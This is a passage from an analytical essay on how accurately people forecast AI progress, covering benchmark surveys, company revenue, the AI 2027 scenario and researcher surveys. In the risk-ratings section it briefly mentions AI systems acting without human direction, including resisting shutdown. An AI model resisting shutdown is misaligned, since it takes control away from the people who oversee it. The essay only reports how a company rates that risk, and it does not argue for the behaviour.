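Cotra judged mathematics well ahead of her forecasts, games a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. The clearest result was on the olympiad, where several AI systems had perfect scores in July 2026. On the journal paper forecast, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that software could check. Critics replied that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper unaided, which the forecast required.

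Overall, she estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. That estimate depends heavily on whether the doubtful cases count as successes. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year, or three by mid-August at a steady pace. Counting the visual novel and the mathematics paper gives four, a third more than expected, while counting only the clear successes gives two, a third fewer.

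Even the faster pace implies a much smaller error than the one she believed she had made on time horizons. In January, several people whose judgement she respected had told her that her forecasts were probably too optimistic about AI.

She had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. Other forecasters told her this was too high, but after Opus 4.6 she again thought it about right. In August she saw no need to automatically raise her probabilities for such extreme events, since she had chosen the ten tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

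## A 2025 survey whose benchmark forecasts mostly held

A failure rate for forecasts has to be calculated from questions fixed in advance, and only four of the 2022 tournament's resolved questions concerned AI capabilities. AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, fixed a list of AI questions at the end of 2024, when people were arguing about whether AI progress was about to stall. Respondents to its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* predicted where eleven indicators would stand on 31 December 2025. Five were benchmark scores, four were OpenAI's ratings of its models' risks, and the other two were AI companies' revenue and public concern.

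### Who answered

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports the answers of 421 people, collected between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. AI Digest recruited them through posts on X, its newsletter and its contacts. Some well-known AI researchers shared their own answers, which may have drawn followers with similar views. Shortly before the deadline, Jonas_ (2025) also invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about risks from AI.

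The respondents were mostly keen followers of AI rather than established experts. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less, so only about 15% of all respondents had more. Half of the respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. A group with these expectations would seem especially likely to overestimate progress.

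### The benchmark results

The last column shows the actual gain divided by the gain the median respondent predicted, as in the calculation for MATH in 2022. A figure above 1 means AI improved more than the median respondent expected.

| Benchmark | What a system has to do | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain / predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Improve the code in seven open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
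| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench | Break into deliberately vulnerable programs, in 40 tasks from professional contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | Do simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | Solve very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

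The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, 7 points too high on one, and 13 and 20 points too low on the other two. For comparison, progress on MATH by June 2022 was about 7.5 times what Hypermind's forecasters had expected.

RE-Bench is the only one of the five benchmarks not scored as a percentage. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a system that beats the expert scores above 1. Given eight hours, the median human engineer scored 0.66 and an engineer at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. The result of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have done better if anyone had tested them. A few respondents predicted scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.8, apparently without checking it.

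Epoch AI first described Cybench as the one clear exception in a good set of forecasts. It later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled that forecast's error and put AI level with the computer-science students who had scored 72.4%. OSWorld scores are hard to compare over time because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages.

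Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast. Across the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these intervals contained the result. The average was 81%, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. Only 127 to 149 people gave valid intervals on each benchmark, and they may have been more careful than the other respondents. Still, these intervals held up much better than those in the Hypermind contest.

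### How the announcement of o3 split the survey

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored much higher on two of the benchmarks. AI Digest then updated the starting scores it showed to later respondents. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

The effect was largest on FrontierMath, where OpenAI reported a jump from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high after it, which implies medians of roughly 11% and 51%. The combined median of 40% was within a point of the result largely because it pooled two groups that had erred in opposite directions, so the survey's most accurate-looking forecast is weak evidence of anyone's skill.

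The early forecast, mentioned in the first section, failed before 2025 began. The 24% is somewhat doubtful because it came from OpenAI's own testing, and OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. In Epoch AI's tests, o3 scored at most 18.7%, still well above 11%.

Sources give different starting scores for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's table gives 71.7% after o3, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score because o3 had five attempts at each problem. With one attempt per problem, the record had reached 62% by the end of December. The median respondent predicted too much progress for 2025 whichever starting score is used. Actual progress was 78% of the predicted gain if measured from 55%, 73% from 62%, and 56% from 71.7%.

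Respondents' rankings also depended partly on when they answered. Daniel Kokotajlo, the commenter who had suspected superforecasters of groupthink, answered before o3 and ranked 41st overall but eighth among early respondents.

### Why Cybench came in high and SWE-bench Verified low

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On Cybench, many stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extrapolating the existing trend. The hardest task had taken the fastest professional team almost 25 hours. Others expected AI companies not to publish high scores, because hacking ability would invite scrutiny. Anthropic did publish a high score for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks it attempted, or 82%.

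AI Digest had also told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had known this and predicted the same 27-point gain, their median would have been 72% and their error half as large. This is a smaller version of the problem in the virology survey, where respondents probably misjudged what models could already do.

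Scores on SWE-bench Verified stopped near 80%, which Epoch AI calls "slightly puzzling". There were sensible reasons to expect a high score. Reasoning models suited the tasks, developers worked hard to improve their results, and benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. But in Epoch AI's own tests, models had collectively solved only 87% of the problems, so a score of 88% would have required one system to solve slightly more than all of those models combined.

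Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were to blame, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% had errors. That judgement now looks less secure. According to a reader's comment on an AI Futures Project post, OpenAI has since turned against the benchmark because its tests are flawed and models had seen solutions in training. Flawed tests would have lowered scores and leaked solutions would have raised them, so the 80.9% could understate or overstate programming ability.

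### Company revenue

Respondents did worse on revenue than on any benchmark. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained that figure.

Some respondents may have predicted total revenue for the year, which would be lower than annualised revenue, but this probably explains little of the error. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two referred to the full year, and the rest were unclear. Anyone who multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate would have reached the same answer under either reading.

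The starting figure was a bigger problem. AI Digest gave it as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 number for OpenAI. Epoch AI later put the end-of-2024 total at about $6.4 billion.

| | Revenue at end of 2024 | Growth in 2025 | Revenue at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | $4.7 billion | 3.4 times | $16 billion |
| Same growth, better starting figure | $6.4 billion | 3.4 times | $21.8 billion |
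| Result | $6.4 billion | 4.8 times | $30.4 billion |

A better starting figure would have reduced the $14 billion gap by about $6 billion. The rest came from these respondents underestimating growth, even though they expected faster AI progress than almost anyone. According to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, who came third in the survey, made nearly the same mistake, forecasting about $17 billion.

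### Risk ratings and public concern

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium during 2025, and a 65% chance that the rating for autonomy (acting without human direction, including resisting shutdown) would do the same. Both ratings had risen by April. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but AI Digest ruled that this had happened too. The fourth question, on persuasion, became void.

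The three median probabilities have log scores of 0.74, 0.62 and 1.74 bits, where lower is better, for a total of 3.10. Answering 50% every time would have scored exactly 3, so the median forecasts were no better than a coin toss. But this result depends on the weapons question, whose resolution is debatable. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave it unresolved because OpenAI had changed its definition of the category. Without that question, the median forecasts score 1.36 bits, compared with 2 for answering 50%.

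Respondents doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help in making such weapons. Epoch AI considers this wrong because GPT-5.2 appears to have met OpenAI's threshold. But a company can raise a model's rating as a precaution, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant benefit to novices on its main measure. The respondents may therefore have been right about the danger, even though they were wrong about the rating.

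They also overestimated how much the public would worry. Gallup, a polling company, asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem. About 0.45% had been naming computers or advancing technology. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. Some of those who predicted more than 5% expected job losses to bring AI to everyone's attention. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a small round number. The median forecast was too high by a factor of 3.2, a larger proportional error than the factor of 1.9 on revenue.

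Of the seven questions with a numerical answer, five had outcomes above the median forecast and two had outcomes below it. If the questions were independent, an unbiased group would see at least five outcomes above its median about 23% of the time, so the results as a whole are not clear evidence that respondents' forecasts were too low.

### Short and long timelines

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but neither group was clearly more accurate. On the benchmark questions, the first group's accuracy scores averaged −0.014 and the second group's averaged +0.059, on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2, where higher is better. A difference at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

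The survey's benchmark results don't favour an earlier or later date for human-level AI, because respondents who gave later dates predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who gave earlier ones. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which announces the next survey, observes that respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for human-level AI, which would naively suggest that AI is on track for 2030. Forecasters can also agree on next year's scores and disagree about how much those scores matter. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects advanced AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away and gives less weight to benchmarks.

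### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first nine months with what happened.

| Prediction in the scenario | What happened |
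|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |

For each quantity, the group compared the actual pace of progress with the pace in the scenario. Overall, AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the scenario's final phase would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

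The 0.65 figure depends on the averaging method. The group averaged by category so that the seven predictions about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, would not dominate. The median of all 15 individual predictions was 0.84. The group also gives two figures for METR's 80% time horizon: 1.04 against a central run of its forecasting model, and 0.66 against the curve it originally published, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw the faulty curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the public forecast.

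One of the worst grades was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The authors had overestimated this speed-up at the start of 2025, before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. After lowering that estimate, they judged that the speed-up had only reached their original figure by the end of the year. AI Futures Project argues in a reply to a reader that this may have made the grade unfairly harsh, because AI did improve during the year.

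The authors graded their own predictions, and many of the qualitative ones they marked as correct, such as that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, could be read generously. *AI 2027* described one possible course of events rather than a median forecast, and Lifland's own median for artificial general intelligence was around 2031. Progress slower than the scenario is therefore weaker evidence of error than progress slower than a median forecast would be.

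Some individuals were much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a 60% forecast by Aidan McLau that during 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward, but none did. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have artificial general intelligence by the end of that year. He defined this as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could, and his company did not have one by then.

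More careful forecasters also expected progress too soon. In early 2025, the paper that introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, called it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of the year, but models working without tools did not. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected FrontierMath scores to end 2025 clearly above 50%, and considered even 75% reasonable. He now thinks he read too much into o3's sudden jump. Between 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus crowd moved its date for the first "weakly general" AI, a single system that passes several specified tests, later, although this is a revision rather than a failed forecast.

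These examples are as selective as a list of overtaken forecasts, but they show that people sometimes expect too much of AI. Participants in the 2022 tournament likewise expected too much of climate technology.

### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project opened a second survey in January 2026 and closed it on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up AI research. The forecasts run to the end of 2026, so they can't be fully compared with the results until 2027.

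The organisers now include a YouGov public opinion poll that asks whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* lets traders bet play money on the result. At one point, the traders gave an 86% chance that the last such poll of 2026 would find more Americans who see mainly drawbacks than mainly benefits.

The reader who commented on SWE-bench Verified also cited press reports from early 2026 that put OpenAI's revenue above $25 billion and Anthropic's at about $19 billion, though Reuters could not verify the OpenAI figure. Those two figures add up to 45% more than the combined revenue of all three companies in December. In a later comment on the blog Second Thoughts, an *AI 2027* co-author wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

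## How large the errors were, which groups erred least, and why

The table below lists the main forecasts by date. Elapsed time and lead are both based on the first result that passed the forecast, and a plus sign marks a minimum. "Disputed" means AI passed the forecast only on a reading of the terms that not everyone accepts. "Unsettled" means the deadline is still to come and no result has clearly passed the forecast.

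| Made | Who | Forecast | Outcome | Gap, or chance given | Elapsed | Lead | Overtaken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Crowd | Olympiad gold in 2043 | July 2025 | – | 4 years | 18 years | Later |
| Sept 2021 | Hypermind | MMLU 57.1%, June 2022 | 67.5% | +10.4 points | 10 weeks | 7+ months | Within a year |
| Sept 2021 | Hypermind | MATH 12.7%, June 2022 | 50.3% | +37.6 points | 9 months | 35 months | Within a year |
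| Sept 2021 | Hypermind | MATH 52%, June 2025 | Passed by June 2023 | – | Up to 21 months | 24+ months | Later |
| Feb 2022 | Christiano | Olympiad gold by 2025 unlikely | July 2025 | 8% | 41 months | – | Later |
| Apr 2022 | Barnett and Besiroglu | At most one of seven milestones by 2026 | Two by July 2025 | – | 39 months | – | Later |
| July 2022 | Steinhardt | MMLU 82%, June 2023 | 86.4% | +4.4 points | 8 months | 3+ months | Within a year |
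| Aug 2022 | Hypermind | MMLU 72.5%, June 2023 | 86.4% | +13.9 points | 2 months | 8+ months | Within a year |
| Oct 2022 | Tournament experts | MATH 80% in 2024 | 84.3% with code, Aug 2023 | 21.4% | Under 10 months | 4+ months | Disputed |
| Oct 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | MMLU very probably below 86.4% in 2024 | 86.4%, March 2023 | 7.2% | 5 months | 9+ months | Within a year |
| Oct 2022 | Tournament, both groups | Olympiad gold by July 2025 unlikely | July 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | 33 months | – | Later |
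| Jan 2023 | Caplan | Mix of As and Bs by 2029 | Two As in spring 2023 | – | 2 months | About 6 years | Disputed |
| Dec 2024 | AI Digest survey, before o3 | FrontierMath about 11%, end of 2025 | 40.7% | About +30 points | 3 weeks | 12+ months | Within a year |
| Jan 2025 | AI Digest survey, all | Five benchmark scores | Two almost exact | −7 to +20 points | – | – | Mostly held |
| Jan 2025 | AI Digest survey, all | Revenue of $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 times | Under a year | – | Within a year |
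| Feb 2025 | Biology experts and superforecasters | AI matches top virology team after 2030 | April 2025 | – | 2 to 4 months | 5.7+ years | Within a year |
| Late 2025 | 77 forecasters | 27% of novices succeed with AI | 5.2% | −22 points | – | – | No, too high |
| Dec 2025 | Panel experts | Hard programming problems 33%, end of 2030 | 33% | – | Weeks | 5 years | Within a year |
| Jan 2026 | Cotra | 24-hour time horizon, Dec 2026 | At least 16 hours by May | – | – | – | Unsettled |
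| Early 2026 | Panel superforecasters, experts, public | AI beats superforecasters in 2028, 2030, 2033 | Level in July 2026 | – | About 7 months | 2, 4, 7 years | Disputed |
| May 2026 | Panel, public | 80% horizon of 3.0 hours, Dec 2026 | 3.1 hours in May | – | Under 3 weeks | About 8 months | Within a year |
| May 2026 | Panel experts, superforecasters | 3.4 and 3.5 hours, Dec 2026 | 3.1 hours in May | – | – | – | Unsettled |
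| July 2026 | Metaculus users | AI wins summer Cup unlikely | Won in September | 15% | 2 months | – | Within a year |

AI systems passed 11 of these 23 forecasts within a year and five more later. The worst miss depends on the measure. Hypermind's 2021 MATH forecast has the largest gap in points, the crowd's 2021 olympiad forecast has the longest lead, and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for olympiad gold has the highest penalty in bits.

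A long lead doesn't necessarily mean a large error in the score. The lead is roughly the gap in points divided by the yearly progress that forecasters expected:

- MATH: 37.6 points / 13.1 points a year = 2.9 years
- Hard programming problems: 19 points / 4.75 points a year = 4 years

The 19 points are the difference between GPT-5.2's 33% and the panel's 14% forecast for 2026, so the four years are counted from the end of 2026. The programming forecast missed by half as many points as the MATH forecast but has the longer lead, because the panel expected programming scores to rise so slowly. A headline such as "five years early" therefore depends as much on the expected pace as on the result.

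### Which groups came closest on the same question

Groups can only be ranked where they answered the same question. The last two rows of the table below are provisional because their questions are still open.

| Question | Closest | Middle | Furthest | Trend extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and MMLU, June 2023 | Metaculus and Steinhardt | | Hypermind | Level with Steinhardt on MMLU, far too high on MATH |
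| AI questions in the 2022 tournament | Experts | | Superforecasters | Too high on MATH and MMLU |
| Novices in the laboratory | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts | Virologists | None possible |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Superforecasters | Experts | Public | Earlier than every group, and closer so far |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Superforecasters and experts | | Public | 3.7 to 5.8 hours, higher than every group |

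No group was consistently the most accurate. Experts clearly beat superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament, but experts and superforecasters differed by only six minutes on time horizons. The public was the least accurate on both panel questions.

Superforecasters usually expect less change than experts, which made their forecasts less accurate on benchmarks in 2022 but more accurate on the laboratory trial, as it had on hydrogen and carbon capture. On ForecastBench, however, they expected AI to win sooner than any other group expected. They may have learned from their earlier misses or simply understood a benchmark about their own work better, but one question isn't enough to tell which.

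Forecasts also differ much more within groups than between them, so you can't predict much about someone's forecast from knowing that they are an expert. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of its expert panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

Trend extrapolation did best where the past record was long and fairly steady. The ForecastBench trend line came within four months of the institute's parity finding, while the panel's medians fell years after it. But extrapolation fails just before and just after a jump. In 2021 the MATH record was 6.9% and had barely improved, so extrapolation would have predicted about 6.9% for June 2022, a worse forecast than Hypermind's 12.7%. A year later, extrapolating the trend of 2.9 points a month would have put MATH at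 100% by the end of November 2023. For MMLU, a trend of 1.2 points a month would have predicted 96% by mid-2024, when the record was probably no higher than about 90%.

Human judgement improved on the trend for MATH in both years. For MMLU in 2024, it erred in the opposite direction. On the 2026 questions, judgement has so far made the forecasts worse.

### Machine-learning researchers

None of these comparisons includes a large sample of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from the 2023 round, which covered 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. The response rate was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

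The researchers estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, with about 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. That makes the forecasts hard to score, because a laboratory may be able to do a task but never try.

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) scored 32 of the survey's task forecasts. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by February 2023, and judged that ten were. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to come 1.5 times sooner. On this evidence, their forecasts were neither too early nor too late overall.

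They were much less accurate about individual tasks, as these examples from Levermore's list show:

| Task | Median wait in 2016 | Feasible by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 years | Yes |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 4 years | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft players using only video of the screen | 5 years | No |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 5.5 years | No |
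| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 10 years | Yes |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 10 years | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 10 years | Yes |

AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and programming, and slower in games and robotics. For six of the ten tasks that Levermore judged feasible, the researchers' median forecast was ten years, so AI could do them at least three years earlier than expected. Of the eight tasks with a median forecast of 5.5 years or less, AI could do only four.

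The researchers' Brier score is less impressive than it looks, because giving every task the same 29% chance, their average, would have scored 0.215. Their judgment of which tasks would come first therefore barely improved their score. Levermore rounded most of their probabilities down to 10%, however, which probably made the score worse. His verdicts are also open to argument. He ruled that AI could not yet write a high-grade high school history essay, and a teacher who marked one of ChatGPT's gave it five out of nine.

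The 2022 round looks worse on language tasks. When it closed in early August, respondents expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, and their median forecast for answering open-ended questions was roughly three years away. Levermore judged both tasks feasible by February 2023, about six months later. Respondents in the 2023 round still expected the Python task to be feasible around 2025.

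The survey's method accounts for some of this. AI Impacts fitted each person's answers to a gamma distribution that gave no probability to dates before the survey. The combined date for a task that AI could already do therefore had to be in the future, however well the respondents knew the field. The survey also kept its old tasks whether or not AI had already done them.

A reader of Levermore's scoring concluded, more harshly, that the 2016 group may have done well by luck, since researchers in 2022 could not date abilities that AI reached within months. The 2016 group gets credit for tasks that ChatGPT completed in the months after the 2022 survey, so it is hard to argue that only those months were unpredictable. Luck is plausible because 32 tasks, many with related outcomes, are a small test.

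### How the researchers' dates moved

AI Impacts also asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast for each question reached 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

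The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next 14 months, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Forecasts for specific tasks moved far less, by an average of one year earlier between 2022 and 2023. Of the 32 tasks asked about in both years, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested these changes among respondents who saw one version of the questions. Only seven of the 32 were statistically significant, all towards earlier dates.

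The researchers had not moved steadily towards earlier dates before that. Of the 18 tasks that the journal version compares with 2016, 15 had later predicted dates in the newer surveys.

Revising a forecast doesn't show that it was wrong, and most of the longer dates can't be scored yet, though one already looks too late. In 2023 the researchers estimated that AI would be able to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals in 22 years. By August 2026, Cotra judged that AI had written a paper fit for a top journal "in spirit". If that counts, the milestone arrived about 19 years early. But the survey asked about AI that does this routinely and also comes up with the theorems, so the forecast has been overtaken at most on a disputed reading of the question.

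Question wording affected the answers more than a year of news did. Half of the respondents named the year by which they gave a milestone a 50% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's implied 34. Forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" differed by about 70 years, although doing all tasks would seem to include doing all occupations. Levermore gives a smaller example from 2016, when researchers put an AI-written top-40 song ten years away but gave it only a 27.5% chance of happening in that time.

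The 13-year shift is still real, because even the 34-year wait was shorter than the combined 37-year wait of 2022. But Grace and colleagues rightly treat such large wording effects as evidence against the accuracy of any single date. The longest leads in the first table call for the same caution, because a panel that answers 2030 when asked for a year might give probabilities that imply a much later date. The ranking of groups is more reliable, since they all saw the same wording.

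Steinhardt claimed that the typical researcher would have done worse than Hypermind's forecasters. These surveys can't confirm or refute that, because the two groups never forecast the same benchmark, but the researchers' misses on Python and open-ended questions in 2022 make it more believable.

### Five explanations

| Explanation | Helps to explain | Does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters misjudged what AI could already do | Virology, Cybench, hard programming problems, revenue | Time horizons, olympiad gold |
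| They extended a slow past | MATH in 2022, training costs, revenue | Time horizons, ForecastBench |
| New methods broke the trend | MATH in 2022, FrontierMath before o3, olympiad gold | MMLU in 2023 |
| Their distributions were too narrow | The contest's 2022 results, revenue | Why most errors were in one direction |
| Developers worked hard on prominent benchmarks | Olympiad gold, part of ForecastBench | Virology, revenue, SWE-bench Verified |

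Some forecasters erred because they did not know the current score, and this is the easiest cause to measure. Starting from the correct figure would have removed half of the error on Cybench and about 40% of the error on revenue. On the hard programming problems, existing models taken together had already beaten the experts' forecast for 2026. Forecasters can also misjudge what a test requires. Barnett lost his bet partly because he had not looked at the MATH problems. Epoch AI found that those who expected slow progress on OSWorld thought it needed skill with images, although AI can do much of it without looking at the screen.

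Unlike the other four, this explanation also accounts for an error in the other direction. Virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory without AI, so their forecast for novices with AI started from too high a baseline.

Forecasters can know the current score and still miss. The panel knew METR's latest record when it forecast time horizons. Hypermind showed its contest participants plots of current scores, and one participant suspected that this pulled uninformed forecasters' answers down towards the existing record.

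The explanation that forecasters extrapolated from slow past progress fits the early cases best. Scores on MATH had barely risen by 2021, and the cost of the largest training runs had stayed near $10 million for years. For revenue, Epoch AI found that many respondents assumed two- to threefold annual growth would continue. Even from the correct starting figure, that gives at most $19.2 billion, far below the actual revenue.

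The panel's 2026 forecasts erred differently, by predicting slower progress than past trends implied. On time horizons, both the experts and the superforecasters predicted shorter horizons than even the slowest trend METR has measured would give. On ForecastBench, all three groups gave later dates than the trend line. Extending past trends would have been more accurate. The forecasters seem to have expected a slowdown that hasn't come, as did the Cybench respondents who stressed how hard the tasks were. Expecting a slowdown did improve Steinhardt's MATH forecast, by about 12 points.

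New methods clearly caused some jumps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of general-purpose models that suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step, after showing no comparable gradual gain as they grew larger. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Minerva's result on MATH had a similar cause. However, Steinhardt attributed most of the 2023 gain on MMLU to larger models trained on more data, the most familiar method, yet Hypermind still missed by 13.9 points.

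A new method can also make forecasts too high. After o3's score jumped on FrontierMath, people who answered the AI Digest survey forecast too much progress. Forecasters can allow for the possibility of new methods without knowing what they will be.

Overly narrow distributions partly explain Hypermind's first misses on MATH and MMLU and the AI Digest survey's miss on revenue. Practice at calibration seems to help forecasters avoid this error. Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, close to the tournament experts' 80%, but he set his 95th percentile at 97.5%, while they set theirs at 95%. Metaculus gave a 7% chance of a score above 97.5% and a 15% chance of one above 95%. Steinhardt attributed the difference between his forecast and the experts' to his calibration practice.

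Overly narrow distributions can't be the main cause, though. If they were the only problem, results would fall above and below them about equally often, and the medians would be right on average. In the tournament, the superforecasters' medians were too low even though the distributions were wide enough to contain every benchmark result.

Comparing benchmarks weakens the case that developers' effort explains the errors. SWE-bench Verified probably received more attention than any other benchmark in the AI Digest survey, yet it was the only one of the five on which progress fell short of the forecast. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often lists it first when announcing a model and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. The explanation also fits poorly with the virology test, which SecureBio had not published when OpenAI announced o3, and with revenue, which involves no benchmark score.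 Effort did matter for the olympiad, where Google DeepMind gave its system extra training on proofs, and for ForecastBench, where developers can design systems around known data sources.

Where AI companies directed their effort may also explain the pattern in the researchers' 2016 forecasts. The companies moved their attention from games to language in the following years. Levermore could count only public achievements, so progress on a game would look slow if laboratories had lost interest in it. This explanation is an inference from the pattern, and nobody has tested it.

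Of the five explanations, the best supported is that forecasters misjudged what AI could already do, because this accounts for a measurable share of several errors and for errors in both directions. It rarely explains more than half of an error, however. Slow past progress and new methods explain much of the rest in the early cases, and forecasters' expectation of a slowdown explains much of it in 2026.

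*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. This bias would raise forecasts, so it can't explain why they were too low. A more typical group might have given even lower forecasts.

### How many independent observations there are

The first table makes the evidence look broader than it is. Of the 19 rows in which AI passed a forecast or arguably did, six reflect results from versions of GPT-4 and four reflect the July 2025 olympiad. A forecaster who underestimated GPT-4 in 2022 would have missed on MATH, MMLU and university exams at the same time.

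A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their mean is about as informative as the mean of this many independent errors:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Average correlation | Independent equivalents of 12 forecasts | Limit, however many forecasts one adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

Nobody has measured the correlation between forecast errors. Epoch AI observes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks rise and fall together across models, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. Errors can be less correlated than scores, since forecasters may already expect general progress. The survey's forecasts ranged from 7 points too high to 20 points too low, which a single shared cause can't fully explain. A correlation between 0.3 and 0.5 is a reasonable guess. At that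 level, a dozen benchmark forecasts would provide about as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

To avoid selection as well, the next table uses only the three benchmark sets that organisers fixed beforehand and reported in full:

| Set | Questions | Results above the median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest, June 2022 | 4 | 3 |
| 2022 tournament, benchmarks only | 3 | 3 |
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | 5 | 4 |
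| Total | 12 | 10 |

If the questions were independent and the forecasts unbiased, at least 10 of 12 results would land above the median forecast about 2% of the time. If each set of questions is treated as a single observation, all three land above the median, which would happen one time in eight. The evidence that forecasters underestimate benchmark progress is therefore between weak and strong, and the correlation between questions suggests it is closer to weak. Two of the ten results above the median, on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, were so close to it that they hardly count as misses.

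The typical error was much smaller than the most famous one. On MATH in June 2022, actual progress was 7.5 times the predicted gain, but the median ratio for the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey was only 1.1. The milestones reached furthest ahead of forecast mostly come from individual questions about distant dates, and there is no complete set of such questions to compare them with.
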